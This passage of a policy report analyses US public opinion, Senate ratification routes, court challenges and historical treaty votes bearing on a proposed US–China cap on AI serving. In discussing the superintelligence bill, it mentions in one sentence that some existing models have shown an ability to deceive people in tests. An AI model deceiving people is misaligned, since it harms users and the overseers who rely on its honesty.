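Another 16% used AI weekly in their personal lives in November, so regular personal users were 37% of adults. The share is probably higher now. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a later survey in which 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. That count includes people who tried a chatbot once and wouldn't miss it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that people most commonly use chatbots to search for information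 and to work, while one in ten use them for emotional support. Some of this small group might fight hard to keep their access.

Suppose that 64% of adults support a cap before they hear about its cost, and that 37% of these supporters use AI at least weekly. If nobody else changes sides, support falls below half once about 59% of these weekly users turn against the cap. If half of the supporters are weekly users, the threshold drops to about 44%. The majority could therefore survive the loss of many weekly users, but a smaller share of them could end it as AI use spreads.

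Americans haven't come to like AI more as they have used it more. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Among adults under 30 it was close to half, although young people are often keen users. In a survey that the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) conducted in February and March, even heavy users were more often negative about AI (34%) than positive (23%). Among light users, 47% were negative and 15% positive.

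Some people who use AI want the government to restrain it. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who regularly uses AI to write assignments but worries about its effects on children and is frustrated that Trump opposes regulation. People who use AI can consistently want limits on it. A teacher or programmer may use it mainly to keep up with colleagues who do, and might be happier if everyone used less. A cap could reduce everyone's use, whereas giving up AI on their own would only put them behind.

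Many people would find AI hard to give up even if they dislike its effects. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that American users would want about $98 on average to go without generative AI for a month. Some devoted users probably raise that average well above what a typical user would ask. People would also want much less than a fifth of the $98 to accept a 20% cut, because they would drop their least useful questions first. A treaty might therefore lose few supporters if it left most ordinary use alone, but it could lose many if it ended free chatbots.

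### Why a majority may not be enough

Legislators care about how much an issue affects people's votes (its salience) as well as which side has the majority. Suppose 600 voters in a district support a cap and 300 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would switch their vote over it, a legislator who backs the cap gains 12 votes and loses 30. Gun control is a strong example. In 2013, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, yet a bill to expand them fell six votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate, partly because its opponents cared more.

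AI has become more salient. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023, and only 4% named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The questions are too different to measure the change, but few people in 2023 would have expected the second result. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. This result shows that stricter guardrails are popular, but not how many voters would abandon a candidate over the issue.

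The voters who care most may want something other than a cap. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest worry, ahead of blackouts (24%) and job losses (21%). A data center ban or a better electricity tariff can give these voters what they want without a cap.

Loss aversion gives opponents another advantage. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much. The subscriber who pays another $11.20 a month loses about $134 a year, so by that estimate the cap would have to bring a gain worth about $300 a year to feel like an even trade. The ratio varies a lot between people and situations, and some researchers find little loss aversion when the stakes are small.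 But many politicians act as if voters are loss averse, and seldom take away a popular service.

Advocates can appeal to loss aversion too, because people would also hate to lose their jobs or control over AI. But those losses are uncertain, while the higher price is certain. Kahneman and Tversky found that people often gamble to avoid a sure loss, which would count against a cap. They also found that people give too much weight to small chances of disaster, which is one reason people buy insurance. Much of a ratification campaign would be a fight over whether voters see a cap as a sure loss or as an insurance premium.

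Timing matters because people judge losses against what they are used to. A cap set slightly above current use would take nothing away at first, but if it were adopted two years later, after use had doubled, it would cut use by almost half. If AI use keeps growing, advocates who wait for more public concern could therefore lose more support than they gain.

### An experiment that would measure the loss of support

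Researchers could settle much of this with one large survey. They would describe a US–China treaty to about 6,000 American adults and randomly tell each person that it would add nothing, $5, $10 or $20 to the monthly price of a chatbot. With 1,500 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 3.6 points, small enough to detect a drop like the one AP-NORC found for electricity. Free users would instead be told that the treaty would cut the number of questions they could ask by a tenth, a quarter or half.

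The description should also vary whether inspectors can check that China complies and whether Congress could choose mandatory safety tests instead. Comparing responses to these versions would show whether people who turn against the treaty object to its cost, distrust China, or prefer safety tests as a cheaper remedy.

Respondents should hear both sides before they answer, as they would in a real campaign. A questionnaire by the Program for Public Consultation (2025) explains the concerns of some AI experts and then gives the views of others who disagree. To measure how much respondents care about the issue, researchers could let them send a real message to their member of Congress at the end of the survey. If support fell from 64% to 55% but opponents sent three times as many messages as supporters, a legislator would learn more from the messages than from the drop in support.

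Even this survey couldn't show how people would react after months of slow answers, or of advertisements from companies with billions of dollars at stake. Some evidence on that comes from a place where a government tried to limit a popular app.

### New York's two attempts to cap Uber

In the summer of 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration and its allies on the New York City Council proposed to limit the growth of ride-hailing companies while the city studied traffic. The proposal would have let large companies add only about 1% more cars over roughly a year, but it would not have removed any cars already on the road.

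Uber nevertheless persuaded many riders that they were about to lose something. It added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed 25-minute waits or no cars, with a button for writing to City Hall. It ran television ads and won support from celebrities and Governor Andrew Cuomo. The city dropped the plan within about a week and settled for a study and more data from Uber.

Three years later, the council passed a cap by 39 votes to 6. It stopped the city from issuing most new licenses for ride-hailing cars for a year, with an exception for wheelchair-accessible cars. Uber campaigned against this cap too, warning of longer waits and higher prices, especially outside Manhattan, where taxis are scarce. The city later extended the cap.

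Since 2015, the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, so the streets were more crowded and a freeze left riders with far more cars than they'd had then. A taxi medallion, the permit to run a yellow cab, had once sold for more than $1 million and was now worth less than $200,000. At least six drivers had taken their own lives within a year, some after describing their money troubles. Taxi drivers and many Uber drivers wanted the cap, and the council paired it with a law that led to minimum pay for app drivers. Uber was also less popular after a series of scandals in 2017.

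AI companies could copy Uber's campaign at almost no cost. By Olson's logic, few users would bother to write to a legislator, but a chatbot could show them a simulated wait under the treaty, write the letter and send it when they click once. Such campaigns don't always work. Congress passed its law against TikTok in 2024 even after the company rallied its users through the app.

AI companies also start with less goodwill than Uber had in 2015. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. But users who distrust OpenAI will still notice if its chatbot gets slower. The government would also have trouble winning the argument, since 63% of voters doubt it can regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*.

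New York's success in 2018 suggests that a freeze is easier to pass once people have a good service and can see the harm from its growth. The same may not be true of AI. Riders could still use subways and taxis, and demand for rides in one city grows far more slowly than demand for AI. The council could also let its cap lapse after a year if it went badly, whereas a treaty is meant to be hard to leave.

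The groups that benefit from scarcity would differ too. In New York, they included indebted taxi drivers, who filled the steps of City Hall and had the public's sympathy. Under a serving cap with free permits, the most obvious beneficiaries would be companies like Google and Microsoft. Legislators would not want to explain to voters why chatbots had become slower while those companies earned more.

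## What would approval by the United States require?

An international cap on AI serving would be harder to approve in the United States than New York's cap on Uber, which needed only a simple majority of the city council. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. An agreement that Congress approves by ordinary law needs majorities in both houses and, in most cases, 60 senators willing to end debate. The president can sign an executive agreement without any vote, but it could do very little to restrict AI companies. All three routes start with the president, and Donald Trump opposes global limits on AI.

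### Treaty, law or executive agreement

The president's negotiators sign a treaty, and the president sends it to the Senate; the House has no vote on it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee studies the treaty, may propose conditions, and decides whether to send it to the full Senate. The committee's chair can stop a treaty by never holding a vote. If two-thirds of the senators present consent, the president can ratify the treaty but doesn't have to.

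Congress can instead approve an international agreement by passing a law, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 1993. Some legal scholars think that major commitments outside trade require a treaty. But Congress used a joint resolution, which passes like any other law, to approve a 1972 agreement that limited American and Soviet missiles. The courts may decline to settle the dispute. In 2001, a federal appeals court refused to decide whether NAFTA should have been a treaty, because it considered the question political.

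Presidents sign many executive agreements without Congress's approval. One of them freed the American hostages in Iran in 1981, and the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of private claims against Iran that the deal required. The Court stressed that Congress had long accepted such settlements, but Congress has never accepted a president's power to ration computing. A 1961 law also bars presidents from agreeing to limit American forces or weapons in a militarily significant way without a treaty or a new law, and a cap on the Pentagon's AI might well count as such a limit.

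### When an agreement binds a company

Even a ratified treaty may not legally limit how many chips Amazon can run. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him, as a treaty required, that he could contact his consulate. In 2004, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. The United States had promised in the UN Charter to comply with that court's decisions, and President George W. Bush told state courts to follow the ruling.

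The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither the promise nor Bush's order bound Texas, which executed Medellín that August. Under the Charter, each country "undertakes to comply" with the international court. The majority read this as a commitment by governments to act later, not as an instruction to American judges. A treaty is self-executing if courts can apply it without further legislation. Under *Medellín*, a president can't turn a treaty that isn't self-executing into domestic law without Congress.

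A clause in which each country "undertakes to limit" its annual serving wouldn't say how much any one company may run, so companies could ignore it until Congress passed an implementing law. Negotiators could try to write a self-executing clause, such as a ban on running any single AI system above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But under the usual view, a treaty can't create crimes or spend public money by itself, so Congress would still have to provide the penalties and pay the inspectors. When the Senate consents to a treaty, it also often declares that the treaty is not self-executing.

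Supporters of a treaty need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it and then both houses to pass the implementing law. If an agreement is approved by law instead, a single bill can both approve and implement it.

With an executive agreement, a president would have to rely on powers Congress has already granted. Those powers cover chip exports, federal contracts and the government's own use of AI, but no existing law clearly allows a general cap on what private companies run at home. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required agencies to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, which would surely include rationing AI.

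### Counting the votes

Democrats will have 56 senators and Republicans 44 in January, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). The 56 include two independents who sit with the Democrats. Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats by December 4, with two races undecided, according to Lee's *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026). The table assumes that everyone votes and that every Democrat votes yes.

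| Route | Votes needed | Republicans needed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | 11 senators | The president, or 34 senators |
| Agreement approved by law | 60 senators to end debate, then a majority in each house | 4 senators | The president, 41 senators, or a House majority |
| Law passed over a veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 11 senators and up to 30 representatives | 34 senators, or 146 representatives |
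| Executive agreement | None | None | The president; Congress can refuse to implement it |

Each Democrat who votes against the treaty raises the number of Republicans it needs by one. If six Democrats defect, it needs 17 Republicans. Absences lower the threshold, because the Constitution requires approval by two-thirds of the senators present. If ten stay away, 60 votes are enough to approve the treaty and 31 can block it. The 34 senators from the 17 least populous states, which have about 7% of the country's people, could also defeat any treaty by themselves.

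The gap between 4 Republicans and 11 may matter less than it seems. In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Stevenson reports political scientist Sarah Binder's argument that, because few senators sit near the political center, a bill Democrats rewrote to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more. If this held for a cap, supporters who could pass an ordinary law would also be close to having the votes for a treaty. But the rewriting might remove the limits on serving.

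If the filibuster were abolished, a law would need no Republican votes. Mesa writes in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that Democrats are unlikely to do this soon, partly because Trump could still veto whatever they passed. The Democrat Jeff Merkley and the Republican Steve Daines have proposed a smaller change that would let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority, but adopting it would take 67 votes.

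A tax on AI serving could avoid the filibuster more easily than a cap could. Congress can pass tax and spending bills with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, which it used in 2022 to put a charge on some methane emissions. The rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another purpose, and opponents would argue that a cap is such a provision, even with an auction. After 2028, a sympathetic president with 51 senators might therefore be able to tax AI use but not cap it. A tax would be more useful for a campaign to protect jobs or save energy than for a treaty that sets a fixed limit.

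### Whose states have the most at stake

Many of the states that depend most on AI elect Democrats to the Senate. The table lists nine of them and includes the Lawrence Berkeley figure for a state's proposed data center capacity where it is among the largest.

| State | What a cap could affect | Senators from January |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | The largest cluster of data centers; 24.9 GW proposed | 2 Democrats |
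| California | Headquarters of Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 Democrats |
| Washington | Headquarters of Amazon and Microsoft | 2 Democrats |
| Arizona | TSMC and Intel chip plants | 2 Democrats |
| Oregon | Intel chip plants and research; data centers | 2 Democrats |
| New York | Micron's planned memory chip plants | 2 Democrats |
| Texas | 30.2 GW of proposed data centers; Samsung chip plants | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican |
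| Pennsylvania | 32.2 GW of proposed data centers | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican |
| Indiana | SK Hynix's planned memory plant; a large Amazon data center | 2 Republicans |

Democrats will hold 14 of these 18 seats. If even five of those 14 voted against a treaty, it would need votes from 16 Republicans, more than a third of the Republicans in the Senate. Party totals therefore overstate the likely support for a cap. Some of the new Democrats also come from states that usually elect Republicans, and Mesa describes Adam Hamilton of Kansas and James Talarico of Texas as moderates.

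The industry in a senator's home state doesn't settle how they will vote, though. Maria Cantwell represents Washington, where Amazon and Microsoft are based, but she signed the September letter asking Trump to consider a pause with China. In Pennsylvania, the Republican Dave McCormick hosted a summit in 2025 at which companies announced more than $90 billion in energy and AI investments, so a vote to stop that construction would be awkward for him. Talarico will represent a state that has just elected a governor who promised to halt such construction.

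The treaty's terms would change which of these senators object. Arizona's senators would worry most about a limit on chip production, Virginia's about whether owners could replace old chips, and Pennsylvania's about permits based on past use. Negotiators who need 67 votes would have to work out the likely objections from every state, and a clause that wins over two senators might lose two others.

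### Why Trump can stop a treaty alone

In his September 22 speech to the UN, Trump said the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he said the country was leading China by a lot and he wouldn't stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes another line from that speech, "whoever wins superintelligence wins." In Putnam's terms, a president who expects to win the race sees little harm in having no deal, so he would accept very few deals.

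The Constitution gives the president the power to make treaties and the Senate only the power to consent. Senators can pass a resolution that asks for a treaty, but they can't negotiate one or vote on a text that the president hasn't sent them. President Clinton never sent them the Kyoto Protocol, although his administration had signed it. Even if Congress ordered the State Department to seek an agreement, a court probably wouldn't force the president to sign the result.

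Congress could try to limit serving at home without a treaty. It could even write a law that takes effect only once China adopts a comparable cap, which would answer the complaint that Americans would be restricting only themselves. But Trump could veto the law. Congress overrode his December 2020 veto of the annual defense bill within days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, but that bill had passed every year for decades and paid for things that nearly every member wanted. A cap on AI doesn't have that kind of support. Philip Wallach, a scholar of Congress whom Stevenson interviewed, thinks overrides no longer look inconceivable, particularly for bills that take power back from the president, which a cap would not do.

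The new Democratic majorities don't need Trump's approval to hold hearings, subpoena documents from AI companies or refuse to confirm his nominees. Hearings could produce the kind of scandal that Wilson thought reformers need to beat a concentrated industry. They could also establish facts that a later treaty debate would depend on, such as how much computing power the companies use for serving.

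Trump's term ends in January 2029, and voters will choose a third of the Senate in November 2028. So the 56 Democrats in the Senate after the 2026 election will vote on an AI treaty only if Trump changes his mind. If he did, the 11 Republican votes needed would be fairly easy to find, because their own party's president would be asking for them. A Democratic president who submitted the same treaty in 2029 would probably find it much harder to win Republican votes, and would face a different Senate.

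### The moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the moratorium bill on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is broader than its common description as a ban on building data centers above 20 MW. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define, so an 8 MW building full of chatbot servers might count. It also covers any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or server racks that use very large amounts of power, even if nobody there uses AI.

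Construction could neither start nor continue at these sites, so half-finished buildings would stand idle. The bill sets no limit on how much existing data centers may run, so people could use their chatbots as before on the day it passed. But it also forbids "upgrading" existing data centers without defining the term. Existing capacity would last if regulators allowed companies to replace worn-out chips, but if they treated every new chip as an upgrade, the moratorium would slowly reduce serving.

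The cut would start small and grow each year. In the earlier example, where the stock has doubled every year and chips last five years, going without replacements would remove about 3% of capacity after one year, 10% after two, 23% after three and 48% after four. Software improvements could offset the early losses, but they would have to come very quickly to offset the later ones. A legislator who thinks the bill leaves existing use alone should therefore ask for a definition of upgrading.

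The moratorium would end only after Congress passed laws that met several conditions. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release. They would also have to ensure that new data centers did not raise anyone's electricity bill or worsen climate change, and that nearby communities could reject them. They would have to prevent job losses from AI and share its profits with the public, and one of them would have to expressly end the moratorium. Since 41 senators could block such a law, a moratorium that supporters describe as temporary might last for many years.

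The bill would put pressure on other countries even though it is not an international agreement. It would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so Nvidia would lose most of its foreign AI sales along with new American ones. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race. The ban might push some governments to copy the American rules and others to buy Chinese chips.

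Under one modest clause, the Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on every AI data center, including its energy use, and could use subpoenas and inspections to support this reporting. This could be useful for a serving cap because energy use gives a rough estimate of how much computing a site does. The United States would need figures like these before it could negotiate a national total.

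LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows that neither version had moved beyond the committees that first received it by the end of August. Sanders's version had no cosponsors as of April 21, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez's began with the nine listed in the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) and had fourteen by the end of August. All fourteen are Democrats, and they include both Democrats in Alabama's House delegation. Both versions expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

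Their prospects in the House should improve then. The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose top Democrat, Frank Pallone, has spoken in favor of a national moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Pallone would normally become chair if Democrats took control of the House, and he could then give the bill hearings and a vote. Still, fifteen sponsors are far fewer than the 218 votes needed to pass the House.

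### The superintelligence bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a different bill on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before building an advanced model and get its approval before releasing one. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could also face a "corporate death penalty", according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September.

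Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and it sets no limit on how many people may use a permitted model. But its definitions could cover models already in use. The summary defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that the best models on sale already qualify. News reports on the bill itself describe a narrower definition, which covers only systems that exceed human abilities. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, which some existing models have shown in tests. If a court read these clauses broadly, the bill would take popular models off the market and so cut serving far more than the moratorium would.

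This bill also has the clearest link to a treaty, because the new department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Those agreements would not have to limit ordinary serving. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI and favors a deal with China, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach".

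The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed it and that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The election has since ended Republican control, but the filibuster and the veto remain obstacles.

### What seventeen senators asked for

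On the same day, seventeen Democratic senators wrote to Trump before his summit with President Xi Jinping. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they wanted a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced models, with technical ways to check compliance. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. People could still use existing models during such a pause, but rules on use could restrict some of those models, especially in the military, where the senators wanted people to keep meaningful control.

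The letter has no legal force, but it is the best public indication of who might vote for a treaty. Its seventeen signers are about a quarter of the 67 votes that a treaty needs, and signing a request to "consider" a pause is much easier than voting for a cap that raises prices at home. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who led the letter, challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats and lost on December 1. Schumer had been pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American chips. A Democratic leader can want both an agreement and an advantage in chips, but China would probably ask for looser chip controls as part of any deal.

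### How a cap could fare in court

Companies would probably sue as soon as the implementing law passed. They would have little chance of showing that Congress lacks the power to regulate AI services, because these services cross state lines and the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce. They would have better arguments about property, speech and who gets to set the limit.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, so it would clearly owe owners money if it seized their chips. Limits on how owners use their property are harder to challenge. In those cases, courts weigh the owner's loss, the expectations behind the investment and the nature of the rule. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. That ruling would help the government defend a moratorium.

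A cloud company that earned more under a cap would have trouble claiming a loss. In the earlier example of a 20% cut with an elasticity of 0.5, the companies' total revenue rises by a quarter. The owner of a new data center that got no permits would have a much stronger claim. A developer that had only leased the idle chips might get nothing. When the government requisitioned a steel company's output in the First World War, the Supreme Court refused to compensate a customer who had a contract to buy some of it. Owners who win such cases usually receive money but can't block the law, so these suits would be a greater threat to the budget than to the cap.

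A free-speech challenge could stop the law itself. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers, and AI companies would compare computing power to ink. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to treat it that way in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Even if it is protected speech, a cap on FLOP that ignores content would have a fair chance of surviving. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025 because the law served national security and did not depend on what users said.

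The danger grows if officials decide which uses deserve permits. A rule that favored hospitals over companion chatbots might be popular, but a company could argue that the government was choosing among speakers. Auctioning the permits would avoid most of this problem.

If an international body adjusted the cap over time, its decisions might not bind American companies. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that American law did not include decisions that countries made under the Montreal Protocol after the United States ratified it. The court also warned that the Constitution might not allow Congress to give lawmaking power to an international body. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a two-member council limit chip production each year, but on that court's reasoning the council's decisions would not bind Nvidia. Congress could direct the Commerce Department to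 turn each decision into a regulation, but companies could then challenge each regulation separately.

Congress would also have to define serving carefully. Courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024, so a judge might decide whether a model that trains on its own answers is being trained or served. Businesses can also generally insist on a warrant before admitting inspectors. The law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for one when an owner refuses entry, and Congress could copy that provision.

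Companies could gain a lot from these cases even if they eventually lost. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days to find and gather their chips. If a judge suspended the American law for six months while the case went on, the United States would miss that deadline, and China could use the delay as a reason to stop complying.

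## What decided earlier Senate votes on costly treaties?

The Senate has never voted on a limit on computing, but it has voted on treaties that restricted American industries or the American military. One explanation of why some passed, based mainly on the 1987 ozone treaty, is that such a treaty passes when the leading producers can sell a substitute and countries that stay out lose trade. Five votes between 1988 and 2022 offer a rough test of this explanation.

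| Vote | Who would bear the cost | What the affected industry wanted | Were rivals bound? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1988 | Makers and users of ozone-depleting chemicals | Limits, with DuPont in the lead | Yes, though developing countries got ten extra years | Approved 83–0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Chemical companies, through inspections and reports | Ratification | Only those that joined; Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had not | Approved 74–26 |
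| Byrd–Hagel resolution on climate, 1997 | Fuel producers, heavy industry and energy users | No treaty | No, developing countries would have had no new limits | Conditions adopted 95–0 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Weapons laboratories and the military | Little commercial stake; the laboratories had doubts | Russia and China had signed but not ratified | Rejected 48–51 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | Makers and users of refrigerants | Ratification | Yes, but China's cuts start later | Approved 69–27 |

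The counts for the last three votes come from the Senate's roll calls. The Montreal count comes from Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467* (1988), which uses a digest of the Congressional Record. President Clinton's message, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy as *Presidential message to the Senate* (1997), gives the chemical weapons count.

### Why DuPont changed its position

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, spent about a decade arguing that regulation should wait for better science. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits.

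*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the change largely to DuPont's commercial interests. CFCs had become a poor business. American consumers gave up many aerosols in the 1970s, and the government banned most of the rest in 1978. This left CFC factories with too much capacity, and prices rose no faster than inflation for more than a decade. American companies also lost an estimated 20% of the world market to European companies, which could still sell CFCs for aerosols.

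DuPont had identified possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but they would cost five to ten times as much, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. A treaty could create a market for them. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 of CFCs, a substitute at seven times the price would add $12, or about 2%, which customers would hardly notice. At that price, a company could sell half as much of the substitute as it had of CFCs and still take in three and a half times as much money. The substitutes were also harder to make, so DuPont expected fewer competitors.

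DuPont also feared stricter rules at home. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, American regulators spoke of an immediate 85% cut in production. The Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut by the end of the century and bound DuPont's European rivals too.

DuPont said it changed its position because of the science. In early March 1988 its chairman said the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. On March 24 the company called for a total phase-out, after scientists reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3% over some populated areas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Maxwell and Briscoe think management had effectively chosen substitutes in 1986. The scientific and commercial motives are hard to separate, because worse news about ozone also made stricter regulation more likely.

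The Senate approved the treaty after two minutes of debate, ten days before the phase-out was announced. Substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. So senators were satisfied without a finished product, because the largest producer had accepted limits and industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes in about five years.

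DuPont gained less from the limits on CFCs than it had hoped. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or found ways to avoid cleaning them. Congress taxed the remaining CFCs to take back some of the extra income from scarcity. A cloud company that supported a cap on AI serving because it expected scarcity to raise its income would also risk customers finding alternatives and Congress taxing its gains.

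### Treaties that protected exports

The Chemical Weapons Convention required chemical companies to admit international inspectors and report on certain ordinary chemicals that can also be used to make weapons, and it gave them no new product to sell. But it restricted trade in some of those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and the industry's main association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The companies had also helped negotiators design the inspections to protect trade secrets.

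The Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 24, 1997, five days before it was due to take effect with or without the United States. The vote was easier because the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so even the treaty's opponents weren't trying to keep them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also urged ratification. For these reasons, senators could accept that some hostile countries had not joined.

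Supporters still had to win over Republicans. The Senate attached 28 conditions, and on the day of the vote Clinton promised in writing that he was prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other countries used it to spread chemical weapons technology. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, then supported it. Republicans split 29–26 in favor, and all 45 Democrats voted yes, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*.

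The Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced CFCs because they do not deplete the ozone layer, but that do warm the climate. American companies, including the one that inherited DuPont's refrigerant business, had already invested in replacements for HFCs and wanted to sell them abroad. An industry study forecast 33,000 more American manufacturing jobs by 2027, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged senators to vote yes, according to Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment*. Countries outside the treaty will face trade restrictions from 2033, which even The New American, a magazine that opposed ratification, acknowledged.

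Congress had already imposed most of the cost of the Kigali Amendment before the Senate voted on it. A 2020 law required an 85% cut in HFCs by 2036, on nearly the same schedule as the treaty. Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito (2022), in *Treaty Document No. 117-1*, supported ratification because no further legislation was necessary. Rejecting the treaty would have left American companies with the same limits and worse access to foreign markets. Even so, 27 of the 48 Republicans who voted opposed ratification.

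Congress could pass a domestic law on AI before it considers a treaty, as it did with HFCs. But the HFC law had the support of the companies it regulated, which a law capping AI serving would probably lack.

### Why senators united against Kyoto's terms

In July 1997, five months before countries adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate used the Byrd–Hagel resolution to tell Clinton what kind of climate agreement it would not accept. This was a non-binding resolution rather than a vote on a treaty, and it needed only a simple majority (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*, 1997). It opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, and any that set new limits for rich countries unless developing countries also took on scheduled commitments in the same period.

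The exemption gave senators with different aims a reason to vote together. Senators from coal states wanted to protect mines, and others feared that factories would move to China or Mexico. Supporters of climate action could vote yes because emissions in exempt countries were growing quickly and would offset some of the cuts made elsewhere. Some of them also thought a good agreement could still meet the conditions. The 95–0 vote overstates the Senate's hostility to climate limits, but Clinton could still see from it that he was nowhere near the two-thirds he needed.

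The Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries easier terms, so an exemption alone doesn't explain the opposition. But the protocol delayed their limits instead of waiving them, and richer countries used more than 80% of CFCs. It also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made moving production there less attractive.

Senators still object to easy terms for China. Before approving the Kigali Amendment, they voted 96–0 to declare that China is not a developing country, and they required the secretary of state to propose removing it from the treaty's list of such countries. A serving cap that gave China more room to grow might meet the same objection, even if negotiators justified the difference by pointing to China's smaller stock of chips.

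Exemptions for other countries could matter more for AI than they did for Kyoto. Moving a steel mill takes years, but a data center in an exempt country can answer an American user's question in seconds. A treaty would need to restrict AI services from exempt countries as well as chip exports to them.

### How the test ban failed

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibited all nuclear explosions. The United States hadn't tested a weapon since 1992, so ratification would have changed little at first. But senators were voting on whether to give up testing permanently while the country kept relying on its nuclear weapons.

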